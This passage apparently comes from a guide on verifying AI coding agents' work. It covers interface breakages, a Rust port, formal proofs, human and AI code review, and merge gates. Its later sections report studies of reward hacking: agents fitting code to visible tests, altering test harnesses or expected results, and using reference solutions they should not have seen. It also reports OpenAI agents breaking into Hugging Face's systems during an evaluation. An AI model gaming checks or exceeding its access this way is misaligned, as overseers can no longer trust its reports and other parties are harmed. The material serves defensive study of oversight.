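Two parts of one product can also disagree about an interface. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it did, on 8.5 million devices, according to Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives this sequence:

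1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version with a new type of detection rule. A definition file listed 21 input fields for these rules, but the code that ran them supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, for the 21st field. The software therefore never had to look at the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard there.
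3. On 19 July, the company sent out two more rules, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field.
4. A validator, a program that checks rules before release, compared them with the definition file. The file listed 21 fields, so the rules passed.
5. On customers' computers, the software tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

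In Meyer's terms, reading the 21st value has a precondition that the list contains at least 21 values. Nothing checked this, either when CrowdStrike built the software or when the software ran. The validator helped little because it compared the rules with an incorrect description of the interface. The automated tests had 12 fixed cases, but all of them put a wildcard in the 21st field.

CrowdStrike made several small repairs. It added a check that counts the fields when it builds the software, and another that prevents reading past the end of the list. It corrected the code to supply 21 values and wrote tests that put a specific pattern in each field. It also began to test every new rule instead of relying on a test of the first rule of each type. The company had not released these rules in stages, and doing so would have limited the number of computers that crashed.

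Nothing in the analysis suggests that an AI agent wrote any of this code. But an agent that edits a definition file separately from the code that uses it could easily create the same mismatch, and any tests it writes from the definition file would share the error.

### How often agents' pull requests break interfaces

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for breaking changes in 4,798 agent pull requests and 1,026 human ones, all from Python projects in the AIDev dataset. A program rebuilt the code before and after each change to a file and looked for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. Two of the researchers checked 94 of its findings by hand and confirmed about 95% of them.

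The agents broke interfaces less often overall. The program found a potential breaking change in 3.45% of the agents' file changes and 7.40% of the humans'. It found one in 11.3% of the agents' pull requests and 21.18% of the humans'.

This comparison is less favourable to agents than it looks because the human pull requests were larger. They contained about 36 file changes each, compared with about 5 for agents, and a pull request that touches more files has more chances to break something. The rate per file change accounts for this, but a few very large human pull requests may explain much of the difference in that rate. Affected human pull requests averaged roughly 13 breaking file changes each, compared with fewer than 2 for agents.

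The type of task mattered as well:

| Share of file changes with a potential breaking change | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents broke interfaces most often in the kinds of work that reviewers are most inclined to approve with little scrutiny. A reviewer who reads "refactoring, no change in behaviour" has little reason to look for a removed function. A team could reasonably run an automatic interface comparison on all such pull requests, including those it considers routine.

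The program found only changes to the form of the code, so it would miss a change in units from dollars to cents. It may also have flagged internal functions that nobody outside the project used. The study measures how often agents change the form of an interface, but nobody knows how many of those changes broke another program.

### Porting Bun with the old tests as the contract

In May 2026, agents carried out what may be the largest published refactoring of this kind. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both have an interest in the project's success.

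No document described everything that Bun did, so the existing behaviour served as the contract. Bun's tests were TypeScript programs that used Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on both the Zig version and the Rust version. Tests that called individual Zig functions would have been useless after the translation to Rust.

Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked that they were running. Separate sessions of Claude had compared the new code with the old. He read a lot of the new code himself, but not all of the roughly one million added lines.

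The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. Sumner says the team has fixed all of them. Several show how a translation can look right and behave differently:

- Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build. The Rust command that replaced it disappears from released builds, along with a necessary step that the programmers had put inside it. Development builds worked, so a test on one of those could not have found the fault.
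- The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files. The new one crashed.
- An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old code had used 2,048. This reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

No test covered these cases, although users' projects ran into some of them. The count of 19 regressions is a minimum because it includes only those noticed by July. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version, so users may well be better off. But the two versions behaved differently even though all tests passed.

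Sumner treated merging and release as separate decisions. When he merged the port on 14 May, he was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release it. On 17 June, Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding 563 Rust filenames in his installed copy. At that time, the latest numbered release of Bun was still the Zig version. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch. This is encouraging, but Claude Code uses only part of what Bun can do.

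### Proving that code meets its specification

Tests try particular inputs, but a proof can cover every possible input. In formal verification, someone writes a specification in a precise language, and a program checks a proof that the code meets it. Dafny is a programming language designed for this, and Verus is a tool for verifying Rust code. Both leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. In Lean, a person or a model usually writes the proof, and Lean checks each step.

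In Dafny, the free-shipping rule looks like this:

```dafny
method ShippingFee(subtotal: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires subtotal >= 0
  ensures subtotal >= 5000 ==> fee == 0
  ensures subtotal < 5000 ==> fee == 500
{
  if subtotal >= 5000 { fee := 0; } else { fee := 500; }
}
```

The `requires` line is Meyer's precondition and the `ensures` lines are postconditions. Dafny accepts the method only if it can prove the postconditions for every subtotal from zero upwards. If the agent writes `subtotal > 5000` in the code, Dafny rejects it, so nobody has to think of testing an order of exactly 50 dollars.

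Proofs used to take so much skilled work that few companies attempted them. Language models are changing that, at least for small pieces of code. Bursuc and colleagues gave models from 2025 a formal specification and asked for code and a proof, usually for a single function. At least one attempt succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures don't show exactly how much harder one language is than another.

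Progress is easiest to follow on DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs stripped of the hints that Dafny needs to complete its proofs. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts a program as solved if any of the models they tried succeeded, and the best single model reached about 89%. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues have since reached 92.7% with a system that lets a model revise its work after each error from Dafny.

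Whole projects are harder because a change in one file can invalidate proofs in others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting finished 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8, and two cheaper configurations finished 2 each. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, but the ones it missed tended to be properties of the whole project. Newer models may do better, and Ye and colleagues suspect that a longer time limit would have helped the slower agents.

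In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new code met every specification but was less efficient. If the shop needs an answer within a tenth of a second, a proof that the answer is correct doesn't show whether the code is fast enough.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof is only as useful as the specification. If the agent made the same mistake in both the specification and the code, Dafny would accept the code, just as tests containing that mistake would pass. Dafny would also accept code that charged 900 dollars for shipping if the specification guaranteed only `fee >= 0`.

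Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found extreme cases of weak specifications in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny programs as a step towards Python code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's programs on a set of simple tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved other properties of these programs, such as that they would not run forever, but not that they returned the right answer. The earlier system's prompt didn't ask for postconditions, so the result is more a warning that "verified" programs may not have been proved correct than a measure of the model's ability.

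The researchers' own system required every proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs in one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. Some of those tests may have been wrong, but the most likely explanation for most failures is that the specification didn't match the task.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, studied more realistic work. They wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose tests OpenAI had audited, and gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8. The model passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues without help and on 95.1% with the correct specification. Some of the improvement came from learning which part of the code to edit, but the pass rate was still about 7 points higher with the specification than with that information alone.

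When the model wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one, with pass rates between 83.8% and 85.6% depending on the proof language. Language-model reviewers accepted only 56% of these specifications. The usual fault was that a specification constrained only some of the functions involved in the issue.

An ordinary team could probably expect less than 95.1%, because Ma and colleagues built their specifications with access to the correct solution and the hidden tests, which nobody has before the work starts. The projects were in ordinary Python, so the proofs covered a translation of the changed code rather than the Python itself. Tests and more model reviewers checked whether the translation matched the Python, but nobody proved that it did.

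The same study offers further evidence that code can pass its tests and still be faulty. Model reviewers looked for inputs on which a passing patch and the accepted solution gave different results. They found such inputs for 26.8% of all 500 issues, or about 31.5% of the passing patches. Ma and colleagues describe the 26.8% as a share of the passing patches, but their own figures don't support that. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, since two correct solutions can handle an unspecified case differently.

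An agent that has written faulty code is a particularly poor choice to write its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models wrote specifications for incorrect programs, they produced a valid one that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. Specifications that wrongly accepted a faulty program did so more often because they copied its mistake than because they were too vague.

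As with acceptance criteria, a person should therefore approve the specification first. The shop's manager can't read Dafny, but she can confirm that a 50-dollar order should ship free and that a 49.99-dollar order should cost 5 dollars to ship. A programmer can then test the specification with wrong answers, such as a 900-dollar fee, to confirm that it rejects them. This takes minutes for a shipping rule, but for a change that spans a dozen functions it could take longer than the programming. Proofs therefore make most sense for small, stable pieces of code where a fault would do serious damage, such as code that calculates payments or checks user permissions.

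Even code with a correct proof depends on its callers to respect the precondition. `ShippingFee` requires an amount in cents, but Dafny checks only that it is a whole number. If another program sends 55 for a 55-dollar order, the method will charge 5 dollars for shipping, as its specification requires.

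## Review by people and by other models

Suppose the agent's free-shipping change passes every test, and Dafny has proved the fee function correct. The pull request also edits the returns page, which nobody asked for, and adds a function for rounding prices although the shop already has one. No test fails, because the returns page still works and both functions round correctly. A colleague who reads the diff can ask what the returns page has to do with shipping, and can tell the agent to use the existing function. If both functions stay, somebody will eventually fix a rounding mistake in one and leave it in the other.

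A reader can also notice that the change solves the wrong problem. If the manager wanted free shipping because customers were abandoning their baskets, the offer has to appear on the basket page, where customers can see it before they leave. Tests derived from her criteria would pass even if the offer were missing from that page, because she never thought to write that requirement down.

People are less exact than tests. A tired reviewer can easily misread `>` as `>=`, and nobody can check thousands of old behaviours by eye. It makes sense to start the review after CI finishes, so the reviewer can spend their time on what CI can't check.

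### An order of reading

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, which is a poor order for finding problems. For an agent's pull request, this one works better:

1. **The request.** Read the issue and its acceptance criteria before the agent's description. A reviewer who starts with the description tends to check the code against the agent's understanding of the task.
2. **The list of files.** Free shipping should affect the fee function, the checkout and their tests. Any other file needs a reason. GitHub advises asking for a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files, or if the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence.
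3. **Changes to tests and CI settings.** Look for deleted or skipped tests, lower coverage limits and new expected values. These come before the application code because a successful CI run means little if the agent has weakened the checks.
4. **Interfaces.** Compare what each changed function or message accepts and returns with what it did before. For each new helper function, search the repository for one that already does the job. GitHub recommends removing duplicates before the merge, since agents copy the patterns they find.
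5. **Error handling.** Follow one important path from input to result, including what happens when the payment service doesn't answer. Agents' tests seldom reach this code, as Dipongkor and colleagues found.
6. **The evidence record.** This is a file that the team keeps with the change. It lists what someone checked, on which version, with what result, and what nobody checked. Make sure that the version is the one under review.

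GitHub's guide allows about ten minutes to review a pull request, including three to follow the most important path. That may be enough for a change to a shipping rule, but GitHub offers no evidence that it is enough for a change to payments. *More Code, Less Reuse*, a January 2026 study cited in the guide, found that agents' code was more redundant than people's but that reviewers felt better about approving it, so tidy code is a bad reason to review faster.

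### What maintainers rejected after the tests had passed

The best measurement of what reviewers find in code that passes its tests comes from METR's March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. The researchers paid four active maintainers to review 296 pull requests by agents. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one pytest (a testing tool). The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They accepted each pull request or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

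Maintainers don't always agree about which patches are good enough to merge. To adjust for this, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of the issues scores 50%. The maintainers' adjusted scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than those of the automated grader, which only runs the benchmark's tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' pull requests that pass the tests.

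When maintainers reviewed human patches that earlier reviewers had merged, they accepted 68%. They judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the refusals probably concerned details. One reviewer's refusal is therefore weak evidence of a serious fault.

Maintainers sorted their rejections by cause. Some patches passed the tests but contained a bug or failed to solve the reported problem. Others solved it but broke something else. The rest had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

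The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could come from the project's standards or from that reviewer's strictness.

METR lists several limitations of its study. The maintainers had no CI results of their own, the issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and suspects that better instructions would remove many of the quality complaints. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also do better. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed the agents' leftover debugging files, which made the agents look better.

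The study also assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the benchmark's tests. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted such a patch on only 1 of 27 issues, and correcting for this barely changed the results. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more flawed tests, but the audit covered tasks that OpenAI's model had trouble solving. If the benchmark's tests often fail good patches, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

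Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest later evidence is *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turned requirements from real review comments into tests. One such requirement is that an error message must name the data type that caused the error. The researchers planted faults in 75 Python projects to create 303 repair tasks, and gave agents both the problem and the extra requirement. Of the 644 repairs that fixed the fault, 221 (34.3%) violated the requirement. For GPT-5.5, the best of the four models, the share was 29.5%.

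When GPT-5.5 wasn't told about the requirement, 45.4% of its successful repairs violated it. A team can therefore save its reviewers some work by putting their usual objections into the agent's instructions. However, the three other models fixed fewer faults when they also had to meet the requirement. Violation rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, because He, Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could violate the requirement.

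### More code than people can read

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, whereas reviewers in a company have to keep up with whatever arrives. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The paper's main estimate is that AI use itself multiplied the number of pull requests opened by 1.46.

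The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

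For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If these shares apply to both periods, the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without a written human review rose from about 61 to 245. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since good code may need none, but it doesn't show how closely anyone read the code.

Despite all this, the usual signs of quality hardly moved. The share of pull requests that merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems fair. It doesn't show that quality stayed the same, for several reasons:

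- The merge rate depends on the reviewers' decisions, so it can't show whether reviewers became too lenient.
- A team reverts a change only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that change. A fee that is wrong for a few customers may go unnoticed for months.
- Programmers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The researchers found no unusual number of fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes merged, but they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files.
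- A constant share can hide a growing number. If 2% of pull requests are reverts, 100 pull requests include 2 and 310 include about 6.
- Duplicated or confusing code makes later work slower without causing a revert.

Open-source projects show a similar lack of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the author. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than pull requests from people. Both can be true if a few long discussions raise the average while most pull requests get no comments.

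*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People formally reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from a few very productive people rather than a general tendency to review AI-assisted code less often. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request. The study suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though longer pull requests could also explain the drop.

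Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, and Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, also publish figures on unreviewed code. Because these figures come from vendors, the counts above are a better basis for decisions, although each count covers only certain kinds of project.

### Whether a senior engineer should approve everything

Treadwell reportedly proposed at Amazon that a more senior engineer sign off on AI-assisted changes. A good argument for this is that an experienced engineer may remember an outage that a similar change caused two years ago and that nobody recorded. In GitHub's guide, Andrea Griffiths calls supplying this knowledge the reviewer's real job, because "judgment requires context only you have". This argument supports review by someone who knows the system well, even if they aren't the most senior person.

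Melissa Cazalet, a senior vice-president at MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, argues in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code* that manual review worked when people wrote code about as fast as others could read it. Now, she writes, "the answer is not more reviewers or more reviews" but automatic checks at the point of merging. Her team builds such checks, so she has an interest in the conclusion. But the study of 802 developers supports her concern about manual review. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. He, Agarwal and colleagues also point to earlier research on automation, in which people relied too heavily on systems they could no longer keep up with.

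*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers altogether. Part of its evidence is that agents went from solving under 2% of SWE-bench tasks to over 70% in about two years. METR's results weaken this argument, since maintainers would have sent back about half of the patches that count as successes on the benchmark. An agent that can repair a fault also won't necessarily notice one in somebody else's code.

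Much of the disagreement stems from the volume of changes. Suppose 40 developers each open 44 pull requests a month, and five senior engineers must approve them all. Each engineer would have about 17 to read every working day, which would take nearly three hours at GitHub's figure of ten minutes each. By the end of the month, most would probably be approving changes after a glance. If only one change in ten is serious enough to need a senior engineer, each engineer has fewer than two a day and can spend half an hour on each. A sign-off rule is therefore easier to defend for payments and logins than for everything an AI has touched. The merge gate is where a team sets who may give that approval and ensures that the agent can't.

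### How well a second model reviews code

Many teams now ask another AI model to read each change first. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested how many real defects such reviewers find. They took known faults in Python projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI reviewers to comment on that pull request. The main test used 174 such cases. The best two systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini and revised their own reviews before submitting them, found about a third of all the defects and between 45% and 49% of the severe ones.

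The projects had merged all 174 pull requests, so their human reviewers had presumably missed these defects or never looked for them. A tool that finds a third of what people missed is useful. But the models' training data may have included some of the later repairs, in which case the models would do worse on new code. Other models also judged whether a comment had identified the defect, and the one that the researchers compared with human experts agreed with the experts' majority on only 71.7% of comments.

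In the same study, the judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Usefulness ratings are a bad measure of a reviewer because sensible remarks about style and unusual cases can make a tool seem thorough when it has missed the main fault. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI reviewers assist people and not decide what merges.

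*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a stronger reason for that advice. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each wrong version was paired with a correct one written by the same model for the same request. Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct versions. The reviewers judged both versions correctly in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

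One way to combine the two errors is Youden's J:

J = share of wrong code rejected − share of correct code rejected

A reviewer's J score is the share of wrong code it rejects minus the share of correct code it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rejects code at random scores 0. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. A reviewer that rejects 60% of wrong code and 50% of correct code scores 0.10. If 100 of a team's 1,000 changes are faulty, that reviewer blocks 60 of them, along with 450 of the 900 correct changes.

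The study concerns agents that build on a false assumption, a fault that reviewers with limited information may find particularly hard to see. Reviewers might do better on ordinary mistakes, or with access to the manager who made the request. But the study included some of the newest models available, so it is not clear that waiting for the next release would help.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps only if it finds different faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a 52.2% overlap between the findings of separate reviews by the same model. It also cites research in which two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Because reviewers can make the same mistakes, a second approval adds less assurance than it seems to.

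The best choice of reviewer may depend on which model wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7 did not. The study suggests that Claude had already caught most of the errors it could find before submitting its draft. Reviewers that could rewrite the code sometimes made it worse, and one replaced a correct rule with one that failed the hidden tests. It is safer for a reviewing model to report a problem and leave the repair to the author, and CI should run again after every edit.

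AI reviewers also report bugs that don't exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people, but also invented some. People working with the models reported fewer imaginary bugs than the models did alone, which supports using the models to direct a person's attention.

### An agent's audit of its own work

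A review in which the agent checks its own change is easy to set up. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. After the agent submitted a repair, they told it to assume the repair was wrong and look for a concrete reason. It did this up to three times and could run the project's tests, but it got no feedback from the hidden tests.

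Between 78% and 85% of these audits changed no code. With audits, the agent resolved 36.8% of the issues and took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt without an audit, which resolved 37.8%. Trying again instead resolved 42.6%. A statement such as "I reviewed my work and found no problems" is therefore close to worthless as evidence, at least from a model like this one. Stronger models may be better at auditing their own work.

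Another method worked much better because it relied on running the code. The agent wrote a test to reproduce the reported fault, and a program applied the fail-to-pass check by running the test on the repaired code and again with the repair undone. If the test passed both times, the repair got no credit and the agent looked elsewhere in the code. The method resolved 52.8% of the issues, compared with 46.8% when the agent made eight ordinary attempts. Most of the gain came from comparing the old code with the new. Without the run on the unrepaired code, the success rate fell to 47.4%, while leaving out the checks of existing tests and line coverage reduced it only to 52.2%.

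Mohsin and colleagues also trained the model to write better tests by rewarding it when its tests caught deliberately faulty code. Training reduced the share of incorrect repairs that its tests accepted from 30% to 12.6%, and the share of correct repairs that they rejected from 32% to 20%. This raised Youden's J from 0.38 to 0.67, compared with 0.15 for the models in *Built on Broken Assumptions*. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different faults, but it suggests that a reviewing model should run the code whenever it can. The trained model's tests still accepted 26% of natural mistakes by other systems, which are closer to what a team would meet in practice.

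### Testing an automated reviewer before it can block a merge

A team that wants an AI reviewer to stop changes should first find out how it would have behaved on past ones. Cazalet describes how MuleSoft does this with Golden Gate, a collection of AI reviewers that each look for one kind of problem:

1. The team runs a new reviewer at least three times on the same set of pull requests that people have already merged.
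2. It keeps only the findings that recur in more than half of the runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.
3. People check a sample of the findings. At least 95% of the recurring ones must be correct, and the trial must cover at least five repositories.
4. The reviewer then comments on new pull requests without blocking them, so that developers can report mistakes.
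5. If it has met the standard, it may block merges. Developers can still override it, and the team can quickly switch it off.

One reviewer was meant to flag changes with wide effects, but only 45% of its findings on 75 pull requests were correct. It repeatedly described routine maintenance as a danger to the whole system, so MuleSoft never showed it to developers.

According to the company's own figures, the deployed reviewers ran about 77,000 times on more than 14,000 pull requests in 30 days, and developers rejected fewer than 0.5% of the findings as false. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, because developers may ignore a wrong comment without reporting it. Repeating the runs can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

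The 95% standard covers false alarms but not missed faults. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious faults, such as a password in the code, could meet it and still miss nearly all the others. Cazalet mentions tests on samples of vulnerable code but doesn't say how many faults the reviewers catch. A team can measure this by including in its trial some past pull requests that caused incidents, much as Pereira and colleagues did.

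Suppose a team has records of 40 past changes that each introduced a known fault, and of 400 that caused no trouble. If the AI reviewer flags 12 of the first group and 8 of the second, it catches 30% of the known faults and flags 2% of the apparently sound changes. Someone should look at those 8 before calling them false alarms, because one may contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet. The team could also give a few of the faulty changes to its human reviewers, mixed in with ordinary work on a separate copy of the code. If the reviewers approve most of the faulty changes within a minute, the team's sign-off rule is providing little protection.

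## Merge and deployment gates that the agent cannot change

A gate blocks a change until it meets stated conditions, and it works only if the agent has no control over those conditions. A sign-off rule provides no protection if the agent can switch it off, and neither does a test the agent can delete or a CI run whose instructions it can rewrite.

Evidence counts only if the agent could not have produced or altered it alone. An agent's own report that all tests pass therefore doesn't count. Running the tests in CI on the submitted commit prevents the agent from inventing the result, but the agent may have written the tests, so someone else still has to confirm the expected values.

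This principle applies even when the agent has no bad intent. An agent that deletes a test it has wrongly judged outdated removes the same protection as one that deletes a test to hide a fault.

### How often agents pass tests without solving the task

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut instead of a solution. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports how often such behaviour appeared while the team trained one of its models on repair tasks. The paper's categories of this behaviour can overlap.

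| Broad category | Share of training runs |
|---|---|
| Fitting the code too closely to the visible tests | 30.0% |
| Looking for an existing solution | 4.3% to 21.1%, depending on where the agent looked |
| Tailoring the change to the evaluator | 8.8% |
| Altering the system that runs the tests | 8.3% |
| Altering the expected results | 3.7% |

Runs in which the agent altered the test system passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. The team then removed tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored the agent's behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed by a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that it solved without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

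Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models read the records of 3,810 runs that had passed their tests. They confirmed a violation only if the record showed that the agent knowingly took a specific shortcut and that the shortcut was relevant to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, they found violations on 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, compared with 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

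The rates depend heavily on what the agent can access in a benchmark. In many of the violations, the agent used reference solutions that it should not have been able to see. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rate was only 1.5% for Fable 5 and 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Luo and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive because a task counted as a violation if the agent took a shortcut in any of several attempts, and because the runs did not all have the same network access. The latest results are encouraging, but a team that switches models can't know beforehand whether the new one will behave like Astra or like Sol.

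### Letting the agent report a broken test

Some reward hacking begins with a defective test. An agent whose correct code fails such a test can't pass honestly, and often has no way to report the defect. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested whether agents would report the defect if they could. Eight models each tried nine programming problems with faulty checks or test data, five times per problem under every condition.

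| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against it | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting a defect | 15.0% |
| A written policy against it | 9.7% |
| The reporting tool and the policy | 5.3% |

The tool didn't make the agents give up more often. They solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, which is not a detectable difference. Their reports identified the real defect 99.4% of the time. With both measures, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models.

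The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only nine problems, and their initial rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez also left out six models that already rarely cheated. Still, a reporting tool takes little effort to add. In the shop, an agent could use one to flag the old test that requires a shipping charge on a 60-dollar order, and a person could then decide whether to change it.

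In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation that included impossible tasks. Gomez notes that OpenAI's analysis named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns.

In Gomez's experiment, 15 of the 19 cases that remained with both measures in place involved altered test files. Such edits don't affect the result of a gate that runs its own protected copy of the tests.

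### Tests that the agent hasn't seen

A held-back test is one that the agent can neither read nor edit while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to evaluate agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the held-back tests combined features that the specification already required to work together.

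The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst run still scored 21 percentage points lower on the held-back tests than on the visible ones. On tasks above 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points, meaning the software passed every visible test and failed every held-back one. Gaps tended to grow with task size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

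Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, rejects this inference because passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't proof of a deliberate shortcut. An honest agent can also fail hidden tests by building features that don't work together. The distinction hardly matters for a merge gate, because either way the visible tests made the software look better than it was.

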